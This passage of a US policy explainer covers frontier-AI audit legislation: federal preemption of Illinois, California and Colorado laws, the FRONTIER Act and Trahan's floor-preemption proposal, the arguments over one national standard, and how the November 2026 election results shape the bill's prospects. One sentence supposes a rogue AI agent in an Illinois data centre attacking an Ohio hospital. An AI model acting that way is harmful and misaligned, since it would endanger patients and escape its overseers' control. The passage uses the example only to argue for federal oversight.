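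States could still protect children from chatbots, enforce laws that apply to everyone, and set terms for the AI they buy, which could presumably include an audit requirement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. California's register might also survive, because it deals with auditors and Section 9(b) is about obligations on developers.

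Without Congress, the president has weaker means of displacing state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband money. In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States may also back down from lawsuits they might have won. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

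On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different approach, "floor preemption", in which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

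A federal minimum standard, or "floor", would probably leave the Illinois audit requirement in place for companies that the federal bill doesn't cover. For companies it does cover, someone would have to decide which law protects people more. Illinois requires one audit a year and the federal bill requires at least two assessments, but Illinois has stronger rules for whistleblowers. A court could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

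### One national standard or several

The best argument for a single federal rule is that it would avoid duplicate audits. A developer offers the same model in every state, so three states could each send an auditor to inspect the same test environment. That would take up more of the scarce experts' time and give more outsiders access to the company's secrets, probably without finding three times as many faults.

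Supporters usually make a broader case for a single national standard. Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored both House measures, fears that fifty sets of rules would make America fall behind China. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, worries that states will define AI products differently and that smaller firms will struggle most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

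His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, because the association assumes faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 by the association's count, and has little bearing on frontier audits. Only three states have frontier safety laws. These laws closely resemble one another, and small firms fall below the thresholds for their main duties.

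Opponents reply that the states acted while Congress did nothing. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" it in court against laws that the freeze's sponsors meant to spare. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". Fiefia, who signed the letter, said "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

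Fiefia also said that states should keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while Washington deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would make frontier audits a federal job, though his own bill covers some of the same ground. His principle seems right, since a rogue agent in an Illinois data centre can attack a hospital in Ohio, and Ohio has no say in Illinois' audit law. But it supports replacing state audits only once federal ones are running. Congress could write that condition into Section 9, and companies would face both sets of audits for only a short period.

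The Senate has opposed freezing state AI laws with nothing in exchange. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to preempt them through the annual defence bill also failed.

### After the November elections

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question covered both rogue agents and electricity bills, so the result isn't a mandate for audits specifically.

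Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January, so someone will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act unless it passes in the last weeks of the session. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, which helps explain why she can consider proceeding without him. Several new and returning members have their own plans. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and is about to enter the House, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a testing process led by NIST.

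The party's leaders have said little about which of these they prefer. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position on the joint committee. These disputes matter because a bill that has to satisfy several committees can easily run out of time, as Obernolte found.

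Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because state laws put pressure on federal lawmakers. Some Republicans are interested, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-chairs a new House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

Democrats have enough votes to pass a bill in the House without Republicans. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them, given their current numbers.

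Trump has reasons both to sign a bill and to veto one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give him the single national standard he has demanded, and OpenAI supports it. But it would also make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Trump, who boasts of his "tremendous" power over AI companies, may not welcome that limit. Trahan's floor would make the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it would also make a veto more likely because Trump would lose much of what he stood to gain.

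States can act before Congress does. Democrats flipped six governorships in November and will hold 30, and any state that copies Illinois's law will make the industry want a federal deal more. If Congress and the president can't agree on one, the first mandatory audits of American frontier developers will begin under Illinois law in January 2028, a year before Trump's term ends.
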